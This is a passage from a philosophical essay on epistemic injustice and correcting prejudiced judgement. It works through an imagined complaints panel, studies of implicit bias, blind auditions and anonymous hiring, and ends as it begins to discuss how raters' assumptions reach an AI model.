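| Isolation | Only the speaker | The last survivor of an Indigenous culture, talking about hunting | Learn the concept from him, since nobody else can teach it |
| Separation | Only another group | Sanford, before the feminist meeting | Send her to that group, or teach her the concept |
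| Ghettoization | The speaker and her group | Black immigrants in post-war Britain, who saw themselves as citizens claiming their rights | Learn the concept from her or from others in the group |
| Exportation | The speaker and another group | Sanford, imagined explaining her depression to her husband | Hear her out, even if his own circle scoffs |
| Obstruction | The speaker, her group and some others | Sanford, imagined as an activist among people who resist the idea | Take up the concept and help to spread it |

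Goetze describes the hearer's task most fully for separation, and the other entries in the last column apply his general account. In four of the six species, the speaker already has the concept, so a well-meaning hearer who tries to help her find the words has misunderstood the problem.

The hearer gets little warning of this from Fricker's definition, because it refers to the difficulty a speaker is having. Someone like Ford may be fluent, and the difficulty is all on the hearer's side. Goetze's requirement of humility covers such cases better, because it applies whenever a speaker seems to understand something that makes no sense to the hearer.

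People can also need the virtue to understand themselves. Goetze suggests that if Sanford's friend had not persuaded her to go to the meeting, she might later have heard of postpartum depression and dismissed it as feminist talk. Her upbringing would then have kept her from accepting the explanation she needed.

### The same complaint heard twice

Suppose nobody in Dana's town or Martin's has the concept of dripping. Dana tells the panel that the neighbours keep saying things. When Martin asks for the worst example, she thinks and says that on Tuesday one of them called out, "You're up early." He asks what is wrong with that. She answers that it's the way they say it, then that it isn't really that either. She stops there, and Martin writes down "vague".

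But his question assumed that the wrong was a single remark, so any honest answer would sound trivial. If he doubts his question before he doubts Dana, he can ask her to describe a whole week. She says that whenever she opens her door, somebody comments on her shoes, her shopping or the time of day, and that nobody does this to the other tenants. She has started leaving before six, and her sister now collects her post.

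Martin still has no concept for this, but he has noticed a pattern. He suggests that they want her to know they are watching. Dana says that is close, but it's more that they are wearing her down. Neither of them had that phrase when the meeting began. Martin asks to speak to the previous tenant, who left after eight months. That tenant tells much the same story, just as haltingly, and the panel postpones its vote.

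This result is good but fragile. Goetze mentions Wittgenstein's worry that a person who makes up a term alone can't be sure of applying it consistently, because a word gets a settled meaning only when a community uses it. Two people in a meeting room barely form a community, while Wood had a group of women who could compare many cases before they chose a name.

Now suppose Dana does have the concept. She says in her usual flat voice, "They're dripping me," and Martin takes her literally and reaches for the maintenance form. After she explains, he assumes the word is slang used by touchy people.

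If Martin now does what worked before and suggests descriptions, he will make things worse. Beverley discusses a story from the childhood of W. E. B. Du Bois, who tried to work out why white children treated him differently. By Beverley's account, Du Bois considered that he might be less clever or athletic than they were, tested both ideas by excelling, and only then concluded that the reason was his colour. Beverley imagines a white adviser offering him such explanations with the authority of an adult. Du Bois would have had to spend his time refuting them. Similarly, if Martin proposes thin walls or a clash of personalities, Dana has to argue against his concepts before she can use her own.

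He would do better to ask what counts as dripping, such as whether one rude neighbour is enough, or whether it still counts if they treat everybody that way. He can ask other people who use the word the same questions, and then see whether the word fits the facts Dana has described. He may still disagree with her after that, perhaps because the neighbours comment on everyone's shopping and she hasn't noticed. A just hearer can reject a concept after taking the trouble to understand it, but if he rejects it because of the part of town it came from, he is guilty of the refusal that Pohlhaus describes.

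So in one version of the conversation Martin should help to build a description, and in the other he should keep his suggestions to himself. He can't reliably tell from Dana's hesitation which version he is in, because a speaker may also hesitate when she has a word but expects the hearer not to know it. He could ask whether people where she comes from have a name for what she is describing.

### How much a hearer owes

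All this takes time, and Martin has other cases to hear. Beverley tries to say how much of this work a hearer is obliged to do. He proposes duties of increasing strength, some moral and some concerned with knowledge. The weakest duties are to avoid adding to the speaker's difficulty and to avoid inferring from it that she is confused. A hearer ought to help when he can do so without much burden, and to use good listening strategies if he has them. If he lacks the skills, he has a duty to learn them for similar conversations in future.

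The strength of a hearer's duty depends on the harm at stake, the burden on him, what he knows about his ability to help, and how few other people could help. Beverley's example is a blood donor named Harrison, whose unusual plasma has saved about 2.4 million infants. If thousands of people could donate such plasma, any one of them would do less wrong by refusing than Harrison would. Few people besides Martin can act on Dana's complaint, and he accepted the role of listening to complaints. On Beverley's principles, he therefore owes her much more than a stranger on the bus would.

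Beverley thinks that a hearer who doesn't know how to help should refrain from trying, because he could easily do harm. That is sensible advice, but it means that Martin learns from Dana's case and only later tenants benefit. Beverley also denies that marginalised speakers have a general duty to teach their hearers, since they may be ridiculed or exploited and the effort often fails. So a concept may fail to pass from one person to another even though nobody has neglected a duty.

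Beverley admits that people with blind spots may not know that they have a duty to learn. He replies that most privileged people have plenty of evidence that others experience discrimination, and he supports this partly by drawing on his own childhood among poor white relatives in Georgia. The empirical work behind his principles is about people's judgements of when someone ought to donate tissue. It may show what we expect of one another, but not how often hearers with blind spots notice those blind spots.

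### From one conversation to a changed schema

Martin has a schema of a proper complaint, in which somebody does something plainly wrong on a particular day. In both versions of the conversation, he sets it aside for an hour and takes in a new concept, but this doesn't show that he will hear the next tenant differently.

Oliveira's account helps to explain why he may not. Oliveira says that people absorb both concepts and dispositions to apply them through socialisation. He imagines two people who see one man swing his fist at another's face and the other fall to the ground. One sees an assault, and the other sees two people pretending to fight. The first may be a small child with no concept of pretence, or an adult who has the concept but was too frightened to notice that this was a live performance. In the same way, Martin could define dripping perfectly and still think that the next tenant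 was being touchy.

People can learn a new concept quickly, as Sanford did. But she had been miserable and blaming herself, and the new explanation relieved her of the blame. Martin's old schema causes him no such discomfort. Beverley observes a similar difference between Du Bois, who had to look beyond the usual explanations because they kept failing him, and the white children around him, who probably felt no need to. The best examples of rapid change therefore come from people who suffered because they lacked the concept, and we shouldn't expect their hearers to change as quickly. These examples also come from memoirs, and none of these philosophers reports an experiment that tested hearers before and after they learned a new concept.

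To replace the schema, Martin would probably have to use the new concept many times and find out when he had misapplied it. He might miss a real case of dripping, or like the idea so much that he saw it in every quarrel about bins. Goetze warns that a person who borrows a term from another group without fully understanding it does not gain knowledge by using it, though long contact with the group can correct this. Oliveira adds that people who join a fringe cult may also find that its concepts make sense of their lives, so a concept may be bad even if it explains everything to Dana's satisfaction.

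Martin would also need to be around people who use the new concept. Goetze thinks that the last survivor of a culture may gradually lose his grasp of its concepts because nobody around him uses them. A concept Martin learned from one tenant in one afternoon seems at least as easy to lose, especially if his colleagues on the panel laugh at the word.

He shouldn't discard the old schema, since a burst pipe really is a single event on a particular day. It is more realistic for him to have both schemas and learn when each applies, much as the immigrants from Hong Kong kept two cultures.

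In *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker gives the virtue mainly the task of softening the effect of hermeneutical injustice on the speaker, and does not claim that it can end the injustice. She says that changing the unequal power relations behind the gaps takes group political action. Beverley attributes to her the more hopeful claim that enough just conversations would eventually remedy the marginalisation itself, but he also notes that she later favoured "whatever works".

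Wood's story supports the more modest view. A just official could have taken her seriously, asked about other women in the department and put off the decision on her claim. He probably would not have come up with the term "sexual harassment" by himself. The women who coined it had first found one another, and they then demanded that everyone else use it.

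## Whether a virtue learned from a culture can judge that culture

The women who coined "sexual harassment" had grown up in the same country as the officials who turned down Wood's claim. Their upbringing had probably taught many of them to put up with what the professor did. They still judged it wrong, using a standard they had most likely learned from the culture they were criticising.

Martin is in a similar position. His parents and teachers taught him what fairness is, and they also taught him that honest people look up when they speak. A sceptic about corrective virtues could argue as follows:

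1. Martin acquired his epistemic virtues, including his fairness as a hearer, through his upbringing.
2. To recognise a bias he needs a standard of good judgement, and he got that from the same upbringing.
3. A standard cannot reveal errors in the upbringing that produced it.
4. So when Martin corrects himself he only rearranges what he inherited, and he has no reason to think the new arrangement is closer to the truth.

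People do mostly acquire their virtues through upbringing, but this is a weaker objection than it sounds. Boot, in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, quotes the philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams, who thinks adults teach children their most basic ways of forming beliefs, and that people learn nearly all the later ones from others too. He adds that whole societies developed these practices, which may respond to reality more subtly than anything one person could invent. Martin, for example, would be worse at judging complaints if he had had to work out for himself what an alibi is.

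Martin's standard came from his upbringing only if "upbringing" covers everything anyone ever taught him, including people who disagreed with one another. Even then, he may still be able to use the standard to find errors in what he was taught. A pupil can learn arithmetic at school and use it to find a mistake in the school's accounts. To rescue the argument, the sceptic needs the more modest claim that Martin should distrust a standard once he learns that he has it because of his upbringing.

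### Cohen's worry about Oxford

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had this worry about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences true because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", from sentences true because of how the world is. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction, while those who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine attacked it, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

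Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor irrelevant if it has influenced a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Upbringing is often such a factor. According to Cohen's argument, as Boot sets it out, it is irrational to believe one view rather than a rival view if you know you lack good reason to, and you lack good reason if you cannot justifiably think your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view. Many people can easily be brought to see that they hold a view because they were raised to, not because they have better grounds, so the argument concludes that their belief is irrational. Cohen didn't welcome this conclusion, since he had learned his own radical egalitarianism in a working-class Jewish part of Montreal, and he invited other philosophers to find the mistake.

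Boot thinks the mistake is to assume that such people would admit to having no better grounds. Cohen himself had studied Quine's arguments and concluded that Quine was wrong. Boot also distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. Martin may have first believed that the river floods in March because his father said so, but believe it now because he has seen it happen six times.

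This works for the river, but not so well for Dana. Martin's distrust of flat voices now also rests on experience, because he remembers plenty of evasive people who spoke flatly. But he judged them evasive partly because they spoke flatly, so his upbringing helped produce the experience that now seems to support his distrust. Near the end of the essay, Boot similarly concedes that upbringing influences how people reflect on their beliefs, which is why Boot considers it irrational to hold an inherited belief without any doubt.

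### When a belief's origin is evidence of error

Whether Martin should have more than a little doubt depends on what he learns about the origin of his belief. A debunking argument attacks a belief through its origin. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives a general form of the argument, in which someone should give up a belief if he learns that the process that produced it would have done so whether or not it was true. In the paper's example, a virus makes people believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and someone who finds out he has the virus no longer has reason to trust that belief.

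Being raised to believe something does not establish that the belief has this sort of origin. Martin learned both of his beliefs at home, but only the one about the river came through a process that would probably have caught a mistake. If the river had never flooded in March, people in his town would have noticed, and his father would have told him something else. But they might have gone on teaching children to distrust flat voices even if flat speakers were honest, because they rarely found out whether the strangers they distrusted had told the truth.

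Vavova separates troubling origins of belief from harmless ones with a thought experiment. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and come away convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and that you were therefore in the unprimed half, because the email has given you reason to doubt your belief that it works.

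Suppose that unprimed participants are right 90 percent of the time and primed ones 50 percent. If you had a 50 percent chance of having been primed, your confidence should fall from 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the chance was only 30 percent, it should fall to 0.78. The experimenter might also have been primed at some point, but she has no evidence that she was, so she can stay as confident as before.

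Vavova's principle is that people must revise a belief, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. Cohen had such a reason because he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, yet their graduates disagreed. At least one university was leading its students astray, and it could have been his. He would have had less to worry about if, say, Quine had swept his students along with his charisma while Oxford's leading philosopher was dull.

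Roger White, whose view Vavova disputes, thinks any trouble in such cases comes from disagreement with other people. But if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, and that would not make their beliefs more reliable. Similarly, it is little comfort to Martin that everyone in his town hears flat voices as he does.

White also objects to requiring independent support for our reasoning, because nobody could provide it for everything at once. Vavova answers that people should revise when they have independent reason to think they are *un*reliable, which is a much weaker requirement than proving that they are reliable. The circularity argument depends on the stronger requirement, since it assumes that Martin may not use his inherited sense of fairness until he has certified it by a standard he did not inherit.

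I think this answers the general argument well, but it leaves a difficulty for Martin. Vavova imagines a person whose beliefs all rest on a single one. If he sets that belief aside, he has nothing left to assess it with, so her principle does not tell him to revise it. Martin's sense of who sounds honest is not quite that basic, but he relies on it whenever he learns something from another person. If a colleague from Dana's part of town explained in a flat voice that people there look down out of respect, he might doubt her as well. He would do better to look at written records, because they have no tone of voice.

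Independent reasons can also come from research on how groups form their beliefs. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses evidence that Americans judge contested science in line with their politics and cultural background. In a 2017 report, 97 percent of liberal Democrats but only 42 percent of conservative Republicans thought global warming was happening. Yet people on the left tended to deny that scientists agree there are safe ways to bury nuclear waste, although the US National Academy of Sciences had reported such agreement. The same way of forming beliefs leads people on the left to a true belief on one topic and a false one on another. McKenna concludes that people on either side who learn this should be less confident, including many who are right about global warming.

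He admits that these topics are too few to settle how reliable the process is, and insists that each subject needs its own evidence. By that standard, Martin cannot dismiss his belief about flat voices just because it is cultural. He needs to know how often people from his town are right about who is lying.

### Criticism from inside

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever taking it into dock. The sailors can replace any plank while they stand on the others. If Martin uses his parents' lesson about hearing people out to question their lesson about flat voices, he can later examine the first lesson too. Vavova gives a reason to think that nobody could do better: evidence counts as evidence only against a background of beliefs we take for granted.

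People who notice a conflict within their culture may reject the wrong part of it. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, appealed to the principles of the Declaration of Independence to condemn slavery. Five years later Chief Justice Roger Taney dealt with the same conflict by ruling that the Declaration was never meant to include Black people. Both positions made the culture more consistent, Douglass's by rejecting slavery and Taney's by narrowing the Declaration. But defenders of slavery relied on claims about what Black people were capable of, and anyone who heard Douglass speak had evidence against those claims. People can use one part of a culture to criticise another, but they usually need facts as well to tell which part is wrong.

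Knowing more facts does not always help people use them well. McKenna cites a study in which greater scientific comprehension was associated with slightly less concern about global warming, at least among people on the political right. Those who understood more science may have become better at defending what their group already believed.

### Evidence from other groups

People who grew up elsewhere can supply evidence that Martin's neighbours can't. Suppose that half the tenants are telling the truth, and that Martin and a colleague each correctly judge whether a tenant is truthful 80 percent of the time. If the colleague comes from another town and her mistakes are unrelated to his, both will be right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent, so when they agree they will be right about 94 percent of the time. If she grew up in his street and makes exactly the same mistakes, her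 agreement adds no evidence, and they will be right 80 percent of the time. When the colleague from elsewhere disagrees with him, Martin learns that one of them is wrong, but not which one.

Martin can avoid learning even that much by deciding that his colleague is biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, describes how the philosopher Hilary Putnam kept his political views despite disagreeing with his colleague Robert Nozick, partly because he thought non-rational forces were swaying Nozick's judgement. Discounting a biased source is often sensible, as when an industry has paid for the research. But people see bias more easily in others than in themselves, so Martin will find it easy to dismiss his colleague this way. Groups can also share a prejudice. If men in both towns think women exaggerate, agreement between two of them about Dana does not test that belief.

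Standpoint theorists think that people can see more from some social positions than from others, at least about how power works. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white American homes as "outsiders within". They saw how the families lived, while their employers could get by without knowing anything about the servants' own lives. Dana may have a similar advantage over Martin, because she has had to learn how panels like to be spoken to, while he has never had to learn how people speak where she comes from. If they disagree about what her lowered eyes mean, she is probably right.

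One objection is that disadvantaged people grow up with the same stereotypes as everyone else. Fricker points out that the picture of women Greenleaf relies on could silence Marge even if she knew it was false. Many standpoint theorists reply that people do not get a standpoint automatically from their position, but have to achieve it by thinking through their situation together. This reply is plausible and fits how Wood's group worked, but it raises the sceptic's question again, because someone still has to judge whether a group has thought its situation through or only persuaded itself of an unfounded view.

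The claim is easier to defend when it is specific enough to test. One could ask tenants to predict how the panel will react to various complaints, and ask the panel to predict how tenants will behave. If the tenants' predictions were more accurate, that would support trusting them about panels, but not necessarily about plumbing.

### Whether Greenleaf is to blame

If people can correct an inherited prejudice only with the evidence and ideas available to them, some will be unable to correct it through no fault of their own. Fricker accepts this about Greenleaf in *Epistemic Injustice*. She argues that a man of the 1950s had little access to the critical awareness of gender that would have led him to suspect his reaction to Marge, and that it is unfair to blame him for not knowing better when he was in no position to.

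She doesn't excuse him entirely, though. At any time, some moral judgements are routine and others are exceptional, meaning that an unusually perceptive person could reach them with the ideas already available. Greenleaf could have made an exceptional judgement and didn't, so we can reasonably be disappointed in him. As awareness of the prejudice spreads, the exceptional judgement becomes routine, and a man who behaves as he did no longer has an excuse.

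This is a sensible middle position, but it may be too generous to Greenleaf. Marge had told him about the rings, and he could have asked Ripley how he got them without knowing anything about feminism. The period he lived in might excuse him for not suspecting his own prejudice, but it hardly excuses him for ignoring physical evidence about his missing son. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has argued more generally that people who seem unable to know better because of their culture have often chosen not to find out what they could and should know.

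Martin has less of an excuse than Greenleaf, since his contemporaries discuss prejudice all the time. But they mostly discuss race and gender, and he may never have heard anyone say it is unfair to distrust people for speaking in a flat voice. Until somebody tells him, disappointment seems like the right response. If his colleague explains it to him and he goes on as before, Dana can blame him.

### Two lessons from the same mother

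Suppose Martin's mother taught him that people who look at the table are hiding something, and that people play down what was done to them by someone they depend on. When Dana speaks, she seems evasive to him. Later that afternoon Ruth, an elderly tenant, says that her son, who pays her rent, "gets a bit loud", and she seems frightened to Martin. Suppose also that he is wrong about Dana and right about Ruth.

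He can't tell this by introspection. Both impressions come at once and feel like knowing people, and he could give examples in support of either. He learned both from his mother, so their origin doesn't distinguish them. Asking which lesson is kinder doesn't help either, because a kind belief can be false.

He could ask how people in his town would have found out if they were wrong. Perhaps many of them worked for the same man and talked freely about him after they retired, so the town could learn how much they had kept back. It had no such chance with strangers who looked at the table and left. This would give him some reason to trust one lesson more than the other, though he may be inventing a history that makes that lesson look more reliable.

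Checked cases would be better evidence. Suppose the association investigated a random sample of old complaints and found that 28 of 40 were true when the tenant had looked down, and 27 of 40 when the tenant had looked up. Martin could then learn nothing useful from a tenant looking down, although with so few cases, tenants who looked down could still be less truthful by as much as 18 percentage points. Suppose the investigators also found something worse than the tenant had reported in 21 of 30 complaints about someone the tenant depended on, but in only 8 of 30 complaints about other people. That 43-point gap is too large to attribute to chance, and it supports his mother's second lesson.

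The investigators might have grown up in Martin's town. If they shared its distrust of people who looked down, they would have upheld too few complaints from such people, and the figures would make the prejudice look better founded than it is. Recordings of noise or photographs of damage would depend less on how anyone interprets a person's expression. The cases also have to include complaints that the panel dismissed, which Martin has no reason to reopen and no authority to investigate on his own.

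## Changing procedures and surroundings instead of persons

The housing association that runs the complaints panel does have that authority. It can order an investigation of old complaints, and it decides how tenants present their cases, who sits on the panel and what members know about a tenant before they vote. Anderson (2012) argues in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* that some biases are hard for even a virtuous person to correct alone, and may be easier to correct through better rules for gathering and assessing testimony. On her view, epistemic justice can be a virtue of institutions as well as of people.

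Anderson compares the distribution of credibility with that of income. Millions of separate purchases can produce a distribution of wealth that nobody chose, and millions of separate judgements about whom to believe can do the same for credibility. She calls such results structural injustice, as opposed to transactional injustice, which one person does to another in a particular exchange.

Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* (2012) lists three sources of bias that Anderson thinks call for structural remedies. One is unequal access to the markers of credibility, such as education. Suppose the panel gives the benefit of the doubt to any tenant who brings a typed log with dates. The rule is sensible, since people who keep logs probably remember better. But if 80 percent of tenants from Martin's side of town can produce a log and only 30 percent from Dana's can, because the schools there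 are worse, the panel will believe far fewer people like Dana, even if Martin searches himself for prejudice and finds none.

The others are the shared reality bias and ethnocentrism, which here means favouring people like oneself. Individuals often miss the damage these do when groups live apart, because they don't connect their sense that someone talks normally with having only lived among people who talk that way. Anderson's remedy is integration, which means bringing different people and institutions together in the same inquiries.

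### The rules of a conversation

Saray Ayala-López thinks that many unjust conversations result from people following publicly shared norms. Madva summarizes this as a problem with the unfair rules of the game rather than the players. For example, the panel's chair might ask every tenant to begin with the worst incident. This works well for complaints about burst pipes, but Dana has forty small remarks to report and no worst one, so she will sound as if she has no case, even to a panel without prejudices. The panel could fix this in one meeting by letting tenants describe an ordinary week instead.

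Medina stresses epistemic friction, the resistance that other people's perspectives offer to one's own. An institution can create this friction by choosing members with different perspectives. Madva cites a 2006 study by Samuel Sommers in which racially diverse juries were more likely than homogeneous ones to consider a range of perspectives, and recalled the facts and testimony more accurately. This result is encouraging for a mixed housing panel, although members who sit together for ten years may develop a shared outlook of their own. Some people also feel a stronger need than others to agree with those around them, so it matters whom the association appoints.

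### How an institution can be prejudiced

Fricker accepts that institutions can have virtues and vices. Her example in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* (2012) is the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black eighteen-year-old whom a gang of white teenagers stabbed at a London bus stop in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks saw the attack and knew where the attackers had last been. According to the official inquiry, the Macpherson report, the police did not energetically follow up on what he told them, and nobody suggested taking him along to search the area. Fricker thinks the police mistook his distress for hostility. No one was convicted of the murder until 2012.

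The inquiry concluded that London's police force was institutionally racist. Fricker explains how a group can have an attitude that its members lack in private, so the finding need not mean, as many people thought, that most officers were racists. She imagines a music society's administrator who also lives nearby. As a resident, he is tired of losing his parking space on rehearsal nights and wouldn't mind if the society folded, but as its administrator he works sincerely for its future. Similarly, an officer may have no racial prejudice at home but go along with the jokes and stereotypes at work until they become part of being an officer there. He then finds it hard to stop, because stopping seems like leaving the group. A member of the Black Police Association told the inquiry that this culture affected Black and white officers alike.

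Fricker thinks an institution can acquire a virtue in the same way, if its members jointly commit to hearing witnesses without prejudice and come to see this as part of the job. That could help with a prejudice the members know about. But if the whole panel shares Martin's idea of how an honest person talks, they can all make this commitment sincerely and still disbelieve Dana.

Radi (2025), in *El giro individualista e ideal en la obra de Miranda Fricker*, objects that Fricker's remedy does not fit her diagnosis. Fricker starts from injustice as it actually is and describes prejudice as affecting people without their noticing. But her remedy requires hearers who are self-aware and have no stake in the result. Radi compares such a hearer to Baron Münchhausen, who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair, and considers it naive to entrust the correction to people who benefit from not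 making it.

Radi's example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Fricker treats the jurors' ignorance as a result of the injustice, while Medina treats it as one of the causes, because the jurors resist knowing what would upset their view of the world. If Medina is right, asking them to reflect would achieve very little.

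This is a good argument against relying on virtue alone, though Fricker's essay on the police shows that she doesn't do so. It is also a problem for the alternative, because Alabama's courts already had procedures, and the people who ran them had much the same interests as the jurors. Moving a correction from persons to an institution helps only if somebody with different interests, or at least different habits, has some control over the institution.

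### The bias of crowds

Some psychologists have come to a structural view by a different route. *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), by Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg, starts from the fact that implicit bias is widespread on average but unstable in individuals over a few weeks. They propose that implicit tests measure which associations come to mind most easily at the moment. This depends partly on the person and partly on their surroundings, so one person's score varies a good deal. When researchers average thousands of scores from the same place, these fluctuations mostly cancel out, and the average shows which associations the place keeps active. The title alludes to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many poor guesses comes close to the truth.

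The model would explain why six-year-olds score like adults, since they live in the same places, and why scores predict little about individuals but more about regions. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, cite studies linking regional average scores to police use of force and school discipline. They also found more implicit bias today in American counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860. Those counties are now more segregated and have wider racial gaps in poverty, and these differences statistically account for the link.

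The most direct evidence comes from the Lai experiments, in which brief exercises lowered students' scores on an immediate test but not on a later one. In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalysed data from 4,842 of these students, grouped by campus. If each student had a fixed attitude, individual scores should have returned to their earlier levels. Mostly they did not, and the correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.25. Campus averages did return to their earlier levels, with a correlation of 0.72. This higher correlation disappeared when the researchers randomly assigned students to imaginary campuses, so averaging alone had not produced it.

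Even very small differences between campuses could produce this result. With roughly 270 students per campus and a correlation of 0.25 for individuals, the averages will correlate at 0.72 if campus differences account for only about 0.6 percent of the variation in scores. A student's campus would then be almost useless for predicting that student's score.

Paul Connor and Ellen Evers build on this in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020). They think implicit bias does belong to individuals, but that the tests measure it badly. If slightly more biased people live in some places, averaging scores by place will reduce the measurement error and make each place's level of bias look stable. To show how little a stable average proves, they averaged Project Implicit scores by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the pattern was reliable, with a correlation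 of 0.95. Yet the weekday explained about 0.01 percent of the variation between people, compared with 6 percent for a person's own previous score.

Payne and colleagues reply that they never denied that people differ, and that an effect too small to matter for one person can matter across a country. If most people leave a film frightened, we can call the film frightening even though individuals feel the fear. They also imagine students who pass a Confederate monument on the way to class every day. These students would score high each time they were tested, and researchers could easily mistake the monument's effect for a trait.

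Both sides can explain the campus data, because students with biased attitudes may choose certain campuses, and campuses may keep certain associations active. Replication Index's *Racial Bias as a Trait* (2019) notes that a low correlation between two tests may reflect occasion-specific errors rather than a real change in the person. Even several retests could not fully separate the two. Researchers could learn more by removing the monument or by following students who transfer. Charlesworth and Banaji found a 26 percent fall in implicit race bias, but this does not show which side is right, since both the surroundings and the people could have changed.

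If the model is right, retraining Martin for an afternoon would do little good if he then returned to an office where colleagues joke about tenants who stare at the table. Changing the office might do more. Payne and colleagues treat the design of less biasing surroundings as a question for research, so the association would have to experiment.

### Concealing who is speaking

A simpler method is to keep the information that sets off the bias away from the person judging. Martin can't react to Dana's lowered eyes if he only reads a transcript. The panel also doesn't need to know how large his bias is, which was the hardest thing for him to estimate by reflection.

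The best-known evidence comes from American orchestras that put a screen between the musicians and the jury. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, concluded from audition records that the screen made women more likely to advance and to be hired. They acknowledged that some of their estimates were very imprecise and that one persistent effect was in the opposite direction. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support the claims people usually repeat about the study.

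Later trials had mixed results. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015), reports a trial in which French firms that had volunteered were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One reason may be that the firms that volunteered already treated minorities well. Another may be that employers who know a candidate's background are more willing to excuse a gap in their career.

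The Australian government's behavioural economics team also got an unexpected result in *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017). More than 2,000 public servants drew up shortlists for an imaginary senior post, and they were slightly more likely to pick women when they could see who the candidates were than when this information was hidden. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions at an ecology journal*, by Charles Fox, Jennifer Meyer and Emilie Aimé (2023), reports a randomised trial. Authors from richer countries did better when reviewers knew who they were, and anonymity reduced that advantage.

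So concealing information stops judges from using it at all, even in fair or generous ways. The French result should worry Dana. A transcript would hide her eyes but not her short, flat sentences. If it also hid where she comes from, a well-informed panel member could no longer explain to Martin that people there talk like that.

### Fixing the criteria first

Hiding information does not stop people from changing their standards once they learn it. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the researchers varied which were men. Participants tended to decide that the job required whatever strengths the man had, rather than crediting men and women with different strengths. For a professorship in women's studies, they shifted their criteria in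 favour of women.

Someone who adjusts his criteria to favor applicants of one gender can sincerely believe that he chose the better candidate, because by those criteria he did. Reflection would probably confirm his belief. But when participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

These were laboratory exercises with no real hiring, and the pattern may have changed since. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trajectory of Discrimination*, combined 44 years of field experiments on hiring. They found that discrimination against women applying for jobs typically held by men had faded in the last decade or so, while discrimination against men applying for jobs typically held by women had not. People may still be adjusting their standards, but one should not assume which group benefits.

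Under this method, the panel would decide in advance what justifies a visit to the building, such as two dated incidents and a witness. Martin could then no longer demand a third incident from Dana after accepting two from a tenant he liked. But the people who write the criteria have schemata too. If the neighbours make their remarks only when Dana is alone, a rule that looks impartial will still exclude her every time because she will have no witness.

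A criterion also helps little with a wrong that has no name yet. Christman notes that until a society has discussed a new kind of complaint, it may be unclear whether the people making it are misunderstood or are asking for special treatment. An institution can accept complaints in more forms, but it can't decide in advance which unfamiliar complaints are justified.

Concealment and fixed criteria are overrides, but unlike Martin's own overrides, they work even when he is tired or has never noticed his bias. They also avoid Alcoff's worry about correcting an involuntary prejudice by effort. A mixed panel compensates for the schema when other members outvote him. None of these measures makes him any fairer on the bus. Only a lasting change in his surroundings has much chance of undoing the schema, and the campus data do not show that it would.

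### Who changes the institution

Structural reforms need people who support them. Madva doubts that such reform could happen unless many people who now go along with injustice began to question their own judgements. Racial justice in how testimony is received, for instance, would require many white Americans to reconsider their scepticism about what people of colour report. Christman makes a similar point about affirmative action in the United States. Many white people resented it because they did not share its aims, and their resistance made it less effective. Anderson thinks structural remedies can enable individual virtue to work, but the remedies themselves also need people who support the values behind them.

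Madva therefore wants to widen the idea of epistemic virtue. He describes a hearer who judges oppressed speakers accurately but tells everyone else that these speakers are unreliable. Nobody would call this hearer just, and the same goes for a politician who votes to stop a public health agency from studying gun violence. A virtuous person also has to support the institutions that produce and spread knowledge. Martin could be fair to every tenant and still fall short if he voted against paying for an independent check of the panel's decisions.

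The structuralists can answer that institutions help form such people. Madva agrees, so he rejects Fricker's claim that reflection comes first. In his view, individual and institutional virtue depend on each other, and "neither comes first; neither comes second."

That fits how the panel might improve, though it may sound like a way of avoiding the question. A colleague who once misjudged a tenant persuades the association to investigate a few dismissed complaints each year. One that Martin had voted against turns out to be true. He is embarrassed, and when the association wants to drop the investigations the next spring to save money, he speaks up for keeping them.

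## How raters' assumptions reach an AI model

An investigator can visit Dana's building to find out whether the panel was wrong about her, but nobody can check Martin's evening work that way. Whether "No. That is the wrong form. Send the other one." is a rude reply depends only on people's reactions. The company that pays him can compare his ratings with other raters', but if they all grew up with the same manners, they will agree with him and his ratings will look reliable.

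### From a guideline to a trained model

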